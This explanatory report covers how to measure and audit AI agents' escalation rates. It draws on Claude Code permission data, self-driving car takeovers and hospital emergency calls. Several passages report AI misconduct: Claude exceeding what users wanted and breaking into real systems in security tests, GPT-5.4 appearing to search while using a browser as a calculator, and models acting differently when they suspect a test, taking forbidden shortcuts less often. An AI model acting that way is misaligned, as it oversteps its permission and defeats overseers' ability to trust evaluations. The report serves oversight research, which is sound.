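Reviewing a programming agent's permission requests is a similar task, because the agent can ask many times in a session and most requests are harmless. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of its plans for a piece of work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts.

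The contrast shows that users push back when they consider a decision worth their attention. But the 97% approval rate alone can't show whether they were careless, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Checking for carelessness requires knowing which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

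| | Number of 1,053 dangerous commands | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped by the tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Stopped by Anthropic's automated checker | 937 | 89% |
| Stopped by the checker but approved by the tester | 800 | 76% |
| Stopped by the tester but allowed by the checker | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Alert fatigue could explain it, but people with long sessions may also have differed from the rest. Paid testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and may have been less attentive.

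The checker's advantage is too large for these limitations to explain easily. Even if every command had needed approval from both the checker and the tester, the testers would have added only six catches, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But a checker can score well by blocking too much, so its false alarms matter too. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of real internal work. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

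Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the checker. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so other differences between the two groups could account for part of the gap.

Many users had already reduced the number of prompts themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they covered practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Each of these choices makes the agent ask a person less often, even if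 it attempts the same actions.

On August 14, Anthropic began making the automated checker the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt. When the checker blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. A company that tracks prompts per session would see a sharp drop when the default changed, caused entirely by the new design. To compare the two periods, it would need to count the checker's blocks separately from the requests that reach a person.

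Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code. It says the checker makes leaving its models working for hours more practical, and that business users who adopt the checker submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the comparison and chose what to publish. But it acknowledges that the checker doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

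### When the bar stays raised

Measures that people take to reduce their workload can outlast the need for them. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of security rules. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular harmless activity. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

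Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular kind of attack, so maintainers apparently didn't review the riskier exclusions sooner. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U explain that adding exclusions when false alarms appear is somebody's job, but nobody is responsible for removing them later. Removing an exclusion is also harder, because someone has to work out why it was added and whether that reason still applies. The collection is public and serves many organisations, so a single company might manage its own exclusions better or worse.

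When the insurer's busy season ends, volume returns to 10,000 claims a week. If nobody restores the 75% threshold, the agent escalates 900 claims a week, which take 90 hours to review. Handlers then have 50 hours to spare, but the agent misses 290 claims a week instead of 200. An escalation rate that falls during a rush and stays down afterwards is a reason to check whether a temporary measure was left in place.

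Counting the agent's rules may not reveal these measures. In the Sigma collection, 31% of the narrowing came from adding an entry to an existing list, which left the rule's structure unchanged. The insurer's log should therefore store the full text of each rule and list, the reason for every change, and a date for reviewing that change.

### Thresholds that depend on staffing

Some operators deliberately link escalation to staffing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when they are short-handed. Such an agent will escalate less on those days even if its cases and confidence are the same as usual.

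Suppose a quarter of the insurer's handlers are on holiday, leaving 105 hours for reviews. At six minutes each, that is enough for 1,050 claims, or 10.5% of a normal week's volume. If the insurer lowers the threshold to match, the escalation rate drops by 1.5 percentage points. Customers don't know the handlers' rota, so if the rate closely follows it, staffing is probably the cause, unless the holidays coincide with a season that brings different claims. Replaying the same claims at both thresholds would separate the two effects.

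Wang and colleagues studied the underlying problem with a mathematical model in which several agents share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search existing records for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty in the model.

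Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let *p* be the probability that the information is in the records, and *a* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

*p* × *a* × (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

For example, the claims agent might need a repair invoice that has a 60% chance of being on file, and each search might have a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point, asking a person becomes better than searching again, but that point depends on how busy the person is.

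How often agents should ask therefore depends on more than their uncertainty. An agent with other work can benefit from asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. When several agents have questions, which to answer first depends on all of them, so ranking each question by its own features isn't enough. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the policy reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

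In the model, the person always answers correctly, and the hundredth question takes no more attention than the first. The policy therefore accounts for limited time but not for fatigue. It also lets agents withdraw a question if they find the answer before the person gets to it. An operator using such a system should record questions asked, answered and withdrawn separately, because a rate based only on answered questions would fall whenever people responded slowly.

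### What to record about reviewers

Four measures can show whether handlers are coping. The table gives the values to expect in a normal week and in the busy week with rushed reviews.

| Measure | Normal week | Rushed week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per case | 6 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Planted mistakes that handlers catch, out of 50 | 50 | About 43 |
| Growth of the queue | None | None |
| Reversals when a second handler rereads 100 approved claims | 0 | About 23 |

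**Time per case.** Review time can fall because of haste or experience. In the security experiment, people decided faster as the session went on, and the researchers couldn't tell whether learning or fatigue was the cause. An average can also hide a mix of careful reviews and instant approvals, so the insurer should record the time for each claim and how many the handler had already reviewed that day.

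**Agreement on planted cases.** The insurer can mix claims with known answers into the handlers' queue, as Anthropic did with commands. Some should contain mistakes and others none, because otherwise a handler who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Fifty planted mistakes a week would take five hours to review. If handlers caught 43, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would be about 74% to 93%, so the insurer would need several weeks of results to detect a small decline. It should exclude planted claims from the escalation rate and make sure nobody pays them.

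Airports already test screeners with planted targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tracks how many each screener finds. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. In the paper's own experiments, which used letters on a screen, planted targets also helped people find more of the rare real ones.

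The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting only inflated repair bills might not help handlers notice a misread policy clause. Planted cases may also make handlers more alert than usual. They are not always the best use of reviewers' time, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

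**Queue length.** If handlers kept to six minutes per claim in the busy season, they could review only 1,400 of the 1,800 weekly escalations, and the queue would grow by 400 a week. If they rushed, the queue wouldn't grow, so a stable queue is reassuring only if review times are stable too. Handlers may also close claims without deciding anything. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a measure of this, the *uninvestigated rate*, which is the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

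In the rushed week, handlers approve the agent's proposed decision unchanged on 780 of the 1,800 escalated claims, and 180 of those approvals are wrong. A second handler with enough time to reread these claims would therefore reverse about 23 of every 100 approvals. If the agent were simply escalating more claims needlessly, approvals would also rise, but the second handler would agree with them. The second handler shouldn't see the first one's decision, and should sometimes reread claims on which the first handler overruled the agent, since a tired reviewer can also overrule the agent wrongly.

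## What handoff rates have shown in driving and hospitals

AI agents are too new to have long records linking their escalation rates to outcomes, but some older systems have such records. California spent more than a decade counting how often people took over from self-driving cars. Hospitals count how often ward staff call for urgent help and how often they report mistakes, and researchers have compared both counts with what happened to patients.

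### Takeovers on California's roads

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their *disengagements* every year. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. News reports often used the totals to rank companies by miles per disengagement. In February 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported more than 9 million test miles for the latest year in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* and warned that the disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies.

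One difficulty was deciding what to count. A driver who brakes because a cyclist looks unsteady may never find out whether the car would have handled the situation safely. The definition mentions only failures and safety, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary or routine one. Two companies with identical cars could report very different numbers if one read the rule narrowly, or if one told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt.

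Routes mattered as well. Suppose a company's cars need a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 500 miles in cities.

| Test driving | Freeway miles | City miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly freeway | 80,000 | 20,000 | 48 | 2,083 |
| Mostly city | 20,000 | 80,000 | 162 | 617 |
| City only | 0 | 20,000 | 40 | 500 |

The software is the same in every row. The last row could describe the first company a year later, after it had turned its freeway testing into a commercial service. The reporting rule applied only to testing permits, so those easy miles would no longer be reported and the company would appear to have become four times worse.

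This exemption covered a lot of driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That is more than 20 million miles a year, compared with the 9 million test miles that all the companies together logged in the latest year.

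A count of takeovers also gives a harmless one the same weight as one that ends in a crash. The Assembly's briefing describes a crash in October 2021 in which a rounding error shut down a test car's driving system, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A tally of disengagements would count that shutdown once, the same as a driver's decision to take over before a busy junction.

The DMV eventually dropped the reports because, in its view, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies had lobbied for the change, arguing that they had to report too many routine events. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules on April 28. Companies now report miles driven and crashes under both testing and deployment permits, along with three narrower kinds of event:

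| Event | What counts |
| --- | --- |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it |
| Hard braking (testing only) | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more |

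Hard braking is the easiest of these to compare because sensors can detect it without anyone judging whether help was necessary. But a car that failed to brake for a pedestrian would record no hard braking, so this measure is useful only alongside the crash reports.

### Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless car can request *remote assistance*. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras and gives advice, such as a path around an obstacle, while the car keeps control of steering and braking. This is much closer to an AI agent's escalation than a test driver's takeover is, because the car initiates the request.

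Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, with a session typically occurring every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023). Cruise added that its cars often asked for help before they were certain they needed it. Without knowing how many requests were precautionary, nobody could tell from these figures how often a car was really stuck.

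Current figures are harder to find. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers. An operator could therefore publish at least three rates, which might differ enormously: requests made, requests answered, and answers that changed what the car did.

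Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles that drive over 4 million miles a week. That staffing level doesn't rule out frequent requests. If Waymo's cars asked for help as often as Cruise's did, each agent would get a request every 42 to 53 seconds on average. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds, so 70 agents might manage that rate, but they might also be answering far fewer requests.

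Motional, another of the seven, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Motional credits its cars' better avoidance skills, which is plausible, but the percentages don't show how much the total number of interactions fell, if it fell at all. With 100 interactions a day in 2022, for example, the share could have dropped to 6% because obstacle interactions fell from 90 to fewer than one while others stayed at 10, or because obstacle interactions fell to 6 while others rose to 94.

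A car can ask for help at the right moment and still act unsafely if the answer is wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An escalation rate would count this request the same way as one that ended safely.

### A surge of requests in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the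 congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Not all were at dark signals, and some were ordinary traffic delays. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly's briefing. San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

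The surge in requests was a useful warning that something had changed, and Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. The cars' cautious requests for help were harmless when a single car sent one and got a prompt answer, but they contributed to gridlock when hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening.

Waymo can now also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This change is meant to lower the request rate in the next power cut. To find out whether it is also safe, Waymo would have to check how the cars behave at junctions where they no longer send requests.

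The new state reports would leave out most of that evening's long stops. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to retrieve the car. Only those could count as immobilisations, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. The utilities commission has a broader measure, the *stoppage event*, which covers stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it isn't always clear whether the help was necessary without an expert's review of each stop. An insurer has the same problem in deciding which of its AI agent's escalations needed a human.

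### Calls to rapid-response teams

Many hospitals have a *rapid-response team*, usually including intensive-care staff, that a ward can call when a patient gets worse. Staff can typically call the team if the patient's pulse, breathing rate or blood pressure is outside set limits, or if a nurse is concerned. The team aims to treat patients before their hearts stop, so hospitals often compare calls per 1,000 admissions with cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions.

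Early studies of single hospitals found that cardiac arrests fell as calls to medical emergency teams rose. DeVita, Braithwaite and colleagues (2004), in *Use of medical emergency team responses to reduce hospital cardiopulmonary arrests*, examined records from a Pittsburgh hospital that had introduced objective criteria for calling its team. Calls rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, while arrests fell from 6.5 to 5.4. Jones, Bellomo and colleagues (2005), in *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests in a teaching hospital*, found a larger drop at a Melbourne hospital, from 4.06 arrests per 1,000 admissions before the team existed to 1.90 afterwards. They estimated that every 17 additional calls were associated with one fewer arrest.

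Neither study had a control group, so other things could have reduced arrests, including better training or a change in the patients admitted. Arrests can also fall because of how hospitals count them. Rapid-response teams often see patients who are dying, and may discuss with them or their families whether to attempt resuscitation. If they decide against it, a later death isn't counted as a cardiac arrest. These decisions may well improve care, but they lower the arrest count without preventing deaths.

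A randomised trial is the best way to rule out these explanations. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a team or to continue as before, then followed them for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with the new team |
| --- | --- | --- |
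| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in harm was statistically significant. Arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, so a hospital that looked only at its own figures might have credited its new team with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

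The trial doesn't prove that calling is useless, because staff in the hospitals with teams called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. This figure resembles an agent's sensitivity, and it is far below the claims agent's 80%. The call rate could therefore nearly triple without staff calling the team for most of these patients.

*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2009) uses the trial's data to examine the share of calls made early, before the patient had an arrest or died. For every 10% increase in that share, there were about 2 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions, but no fewer unplanned intensive-care admissions. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an arrest that triggers a call also lowers the share of early calls. A hospital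 with 80 early calls and 20 arrest calls has a share of 80%. If arrest calls rise to 30 for an unrelated reason, the share drops to 73%, even though staff are just as willing to call early.

Late calls to a hospital's medical emergency team are associated with worse outcomes. In *Delayed medical emergency team calls and associated outcomes*, Boniatti, Azzolini and colleagues (2014) found that calls came late for 21% of patients at a Brazilian hospital. Within 30 days, 62% of those patients had died, compared with 42% of the others. Part of the gap may arise because staff hesitate more over patients who are frail or already close to death. Still, the call rate counts early and late calls equally, so it can't be used to detect delays.

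### Reports of mistakes

Hospitals also ask staff to report *incidents*, which are events that harmed a patient or could have. A high number of reports could mean that a hospital has many incidents or that its staff report more of them. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 incidents and staff report 10% of them, while another of the same size has 400 and staff report 40%. The second hospital is safer but files more reports, 160 compared with 100.

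*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared hospitals using data from England's national reporting system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have better safety culture results in a staff survey and better ratings for managing risk, but reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates adjusted for the kinds of patients treated. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than five million reports from the same system. It also found no link with mortality, although hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims against them.

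The link with culture supports the idea that frequent reporting is a good sign. But this evidence is partly circular, because staff who feel safe speaking up will probably both file more reports and describe their workplace favourably in a survey. The lack of a link with mortality is also hard to interpret. Most incidents don't kill anyone, and most hospital deaths come from illness, so even a real improvement in safety might barely change the death rate.

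*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) measured how often hospital staff failed to report incidents. Reviewers read the notes from 1,006 admissions at an English hospital and compared what they found with the reports staff had filed. Together, the two methods identified 324 incidents, of which staff had reported only 54 (17%). The reviewers missed 21 of the incidents that staff had reported.

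### Which lessons apply to AI agents

In all three fields, the rate depended on both how often help was needed and how readily someone asked for it. The most informative studies measured need separately, by checking patients' notes for calls and reports that staff should have made. An insurer can do this with an audit sample, or start from cases of harm as the Australian researchers did. Suppose customer complaints revealed errors in 60 of last quarter's claims, and the agent had escalated only 18 of those claims. That 30% would be worrying whatever the overall escalation rate was. It wouldn't estimate the agent's sensitivity across all claims, because handlers probably corrected most of the errors in escalated claims before customers could complain.

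Hospital staff and AI agents may fail to escalate for different reasons. A nurse may hesitate to call a senior doctor who might be annoyed, and a doctor may not report a mistake for fear of blame. Hospitals try to remove those fears, so a rise in reports can be a good sign even if harm hasn't changed. An AI agent has no career to protect, though training or a target can still reward it for handling cases itself. A rise in its escalations therefore isn't evidence of a more open culture, and may come from a one-line change to its prompt.

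Habits on a hospital ward usually change person by person, over months. A software update can change every decision an agent makes overnight, so years of stable escalation rates under the old version are weak evidence about the new one. But an operator can replay old cases with the new version, while a hospital can't repeat a patient's stay to see whether a nurse would call for help sooner.

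## Finding the cause and choosing a response

After the claims agent's escalation rate falls from 12% to 9%, the insurer learns the right answers only for the 900 claims that handlers decide. Any new mistakes would be among the 9,100 claims that the agent keeps.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release defendants at random, so the records of those released are a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

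Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses why such corrections often fail with selective labels. Weighting requires at least a few examples of each kind of case. If the agent never escalates a small claim for a broken window, the insurer has no reviewed claim of that kind to weight. Escalated and kept claims may also differ in ways that the log doesn't record.

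Lakkaraju and colleagues' method uses cases on which human decision-makers disagree, because a lenient decision-maker may allow an outcome to be observed that a stricter one would have prevented anyone from seeing. The insurer can create similar variation by sending a random tenth of claims to a copy of the agent with an 85% threshold instead of 75%. Handlers then decide some claims that the ordinary agent would have decided itself. But they still see no claims above 85% confidence, where an overconfident agent's worst mistakes may be, so the insurer also needs an audit sample that covers those claims.

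### Designing the audit

Software should pick the claims at random from the full list of kept claims. If handlers choose, they will pick claims that look odd, and the miss rate among those will be a poor estimate of the rate among the rest.

The list can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. An AI agent first looked for transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of them and found three incidents. The initial search had missed another set, which contained a fourth. A random sample of the 141,000, however large, would also have missed it. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

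Reviewers shouldn't know which claims the agent handled without escalating, because they may assume that a claim already paid was fine. The insurer can mix audited claims into the ordinary queue and hide the agent's decision, its notes and the payment status on every claim there. Mixing also gives reviewers less reason to expect that nothing is wrong. In the scenarios considered here, at most about one in 20 of the 400 audited claims would need correcting. With the 900 escalated claims added, about two in five or more of the claims in the queue would need a human.

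Some types of claim warrant a higher audit rate. Suppose 1,100 of the 9,100 kept claims are for theft, which the insurer considers risky. If it audits 200 of those and 200 of the other 8,000, each audited theft claim represents 5.5 claims and each of the other audited claims represents 40.

| Type | Kept | Audited | Mistakes found | Weight | Estimated mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
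| Theft | 1,100 | 200 | 24 | 5.5 | 132 |
| Other | 8,000 | 200 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| Total | 9,100 | 400 | 32 | | 452 |

The estimated miss rate is 452 / 9,100 = 5.0%. Without the weights, it would be 32 / 400 = 8%, which is much too high. The uneven sample makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.1, but the insurer learns far more about theft, because an even sample of 400 would have included only about 48 theft claims.

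If an audit finds no mistakes, the miss rate could still be above zero. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). A clean audit of 400 claims is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.75%, or 68 missed claims a week, and a clean audit of 50 claims of a new type with a rate of up to 6%. To show that a disastrous error happens in fewer than one claim in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 clean reviews, so it has to guard against such errors in some other way.

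### Solving the fall to 9%

The insurer audits 400 kept claims, chosen evenly this time. At six minutes each, the reviews take 40 hours. Handlers have 50 hours free, since 900 escalations take 90 of their 140 hours. The table shows what to expect under the three explanations from the running example.

| | Misses expected in 400 | Range in 95% of samples | Escalation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
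| Before the fall | 9 | 4–15 | 67% |
| Easier cases | 5 | 1–10 | 54% |
| Under-escalation | 20 | 12–29 | 61% |
| Better discrimination | 7 | 2–12 | 94% |

Finding 20 misses would point to under-escalation, because the other two explanations would hardly ever produce so many. Finding six would make under-escalation on this scale very unlikely, but either of the other explanations could easily produce that number. Precision can distinguish between those two, because it would be 54% under one and 94% under the other, and 900 reviewed escalations are enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

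Precision isn't enough without the audit, since it would also be 54% if the claims were no easier and sensitivity had dropped to 48%. The audit would then find about 23 misses instead of five.

An intermediate audit result, such as eleven misses, would be about equally probable whether the cases got easier or the agent is under-escalating. Precision gives some evidence for one explanation or the other, but auditing more claims is safer. In a sample of 1,000, the expected number of misses is 13 if the cases got easier and 49 if the agent is under-escalating, a gap large enough to make the two causes easy to tell apart.

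The insurer can also fill in the whole table of claims instead of choosing between ready-made explanations. If 20 of 400 audited claims were wrongly kept, about 5% of the 9,100 kept claims, or 455, should have gone to a human. Handlers found that 550 of the escalated claims needed a human, so about 1,005 claims did in total, and the agent's sensitivity was about 55%. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 3.1% to 7.6%, which puts sensitivity between about 44% and 66%, well below the old 80%.

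If the audit finds five misses, the interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 2.9%, which includes the old rate of 2.3%. The insurer could rule out serious under-escalation, but it couldn't yet say that the agent makes fewer mistakes than before. It would need to audit about 1,700 claims to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate had fallen from 2.3% to 1.3%.

All of this requires a miss rate from before the escalation rate fell. An insurer that has never audited can estimate the earlier miss rate by reviewing a random sample from the old log, provided the log still holds everything a reviewer needs to decide a claim.

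### Adding a model's judgements

Reviews by people are expensive, so an operator may want a second AI model to check every kept case. A model's verdicts can be wrong in a consistent direction, but a small human audit can measure the error and correct for it. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form:

estimated miss rate = model's rate on unaudited cases + (humans' rate − model's rate on audited cases)

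Suppose a model flags 5.9% of the 8,700 unaudited claims. In the audit of 400, it flags 24 claims and handlers find 20 mistakes, so its rate is one percentage point too high. Subtracting that point gives an estimated mistake rate of 4.9%. If the model and the handlers disagree on only 10 of the 400 claims, the standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the handlers' findings alone. Without the model, the insurer would need about 690 human reviews for the same precision.

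*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into a continuous alarm. The method calculates the average error rate since monitoring began, with a lower bound that stays valid no matter how often it is checked. The alarm goes off when that bound exceeds the sum of the normal error rate, an allowance for uncertainty and a chosen tolerance. The method also weights the model's contribution by how well its past verdicts matched the true labels, so a poor model counts for less. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the model is inaccurate, though an inaccurate model saves little work.

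In one test, they monitored a small language model answering questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone, a modest reduction in the delay from 250 steps to 220. With GPT-4.1 as the judging model, the alarm came at about step 450. In a test on images with increasing amounts of random noise, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm.

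Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history, because 200 good steps dilute the bad ones that follow. The insurer could restart the average at each release. It would probably also want a lower chance of false alarms than the 25% Zhang and colleagues allowed, but a stricter limit means a longer wait.

### Replaying old cases

An audit can show that the agent misses more claims, but not whether a new version is responsible. To check that, the insurer can run the same past claims through the old and new versions and compare the results claim by claim.

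Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for this, the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions. An outcome might be to answer, abstain, escalate or authorise an action. In the earlier replay of 2,000 claims, the old version escalated 240 and the new one 180. A full count might look like this:

| Outcome | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Both versions escalate | 150 |
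| Only the old version escalates | 90 |
| Only the new version escalates | 30 |
| Both keep it, but one pays and the other refuses | 40 |
| Both keep it and make the same choice | 1,690 |

The two versions' escalation rates differ by three percentage points, but their outcomes differ on 160 claims, or 8%. The 40 claims that one version would pay and the other would refuse don't affect the escalation rate.

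Testing both versions on the same claims also reduces the role of chance. If both were equally cautious, the 120 claims that only one of them escalates would split about evenly, and the typical difference between the two groups would be about 11 claims, or one standard error. The actual difference is 60, about five and a half standard errors. If the insurer instead gave each version its own 2,000 claims, the same three-point gap would be only about three standard errors.

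Abbas and colleagues point out that a changed outcome may be an improvement, and that their measure can't detect changes in an answer's content. If the new version pays $900 where the old one paid $400, both outcomes count as "pay", so the insurer has to check the amounts too. It should also add recent claims to the fixed set, because an agent that does well on last year's claims can still do badly on this month's.

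OpenAI uses a large-scale version of this method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one, to estimate how often that model would misbehave after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the replays were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

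The largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Perfect copies of live use would have reproduced the live rates, but these replays did not. Most of the largest errors came from this difference between replays and live use, not from a change in what users asked.

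The insurer can run the same check. Suppose the old version escalated 12% of a set of claims in live use but escalates only 10.5% of them in a replay. The replay set-up then accounts for the 1.5-point difference, and the insurer should fix it before comparing versions. Tools are a likely cause. The repair-price database, for example, holds today's prices, not those of last March. In replays of programming work, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results. A checking model then had to pick the real session from a pair, and it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model lacked that material, the figure was only 11.6%.

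### When the agent suspects a test

A replay is less informative if the agent behaves differently because it suspects a test, and recent models often suspect one. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

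An agent's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the idea of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but objects that Anthropic doesn't report the size or direction of the effect. In a small and tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

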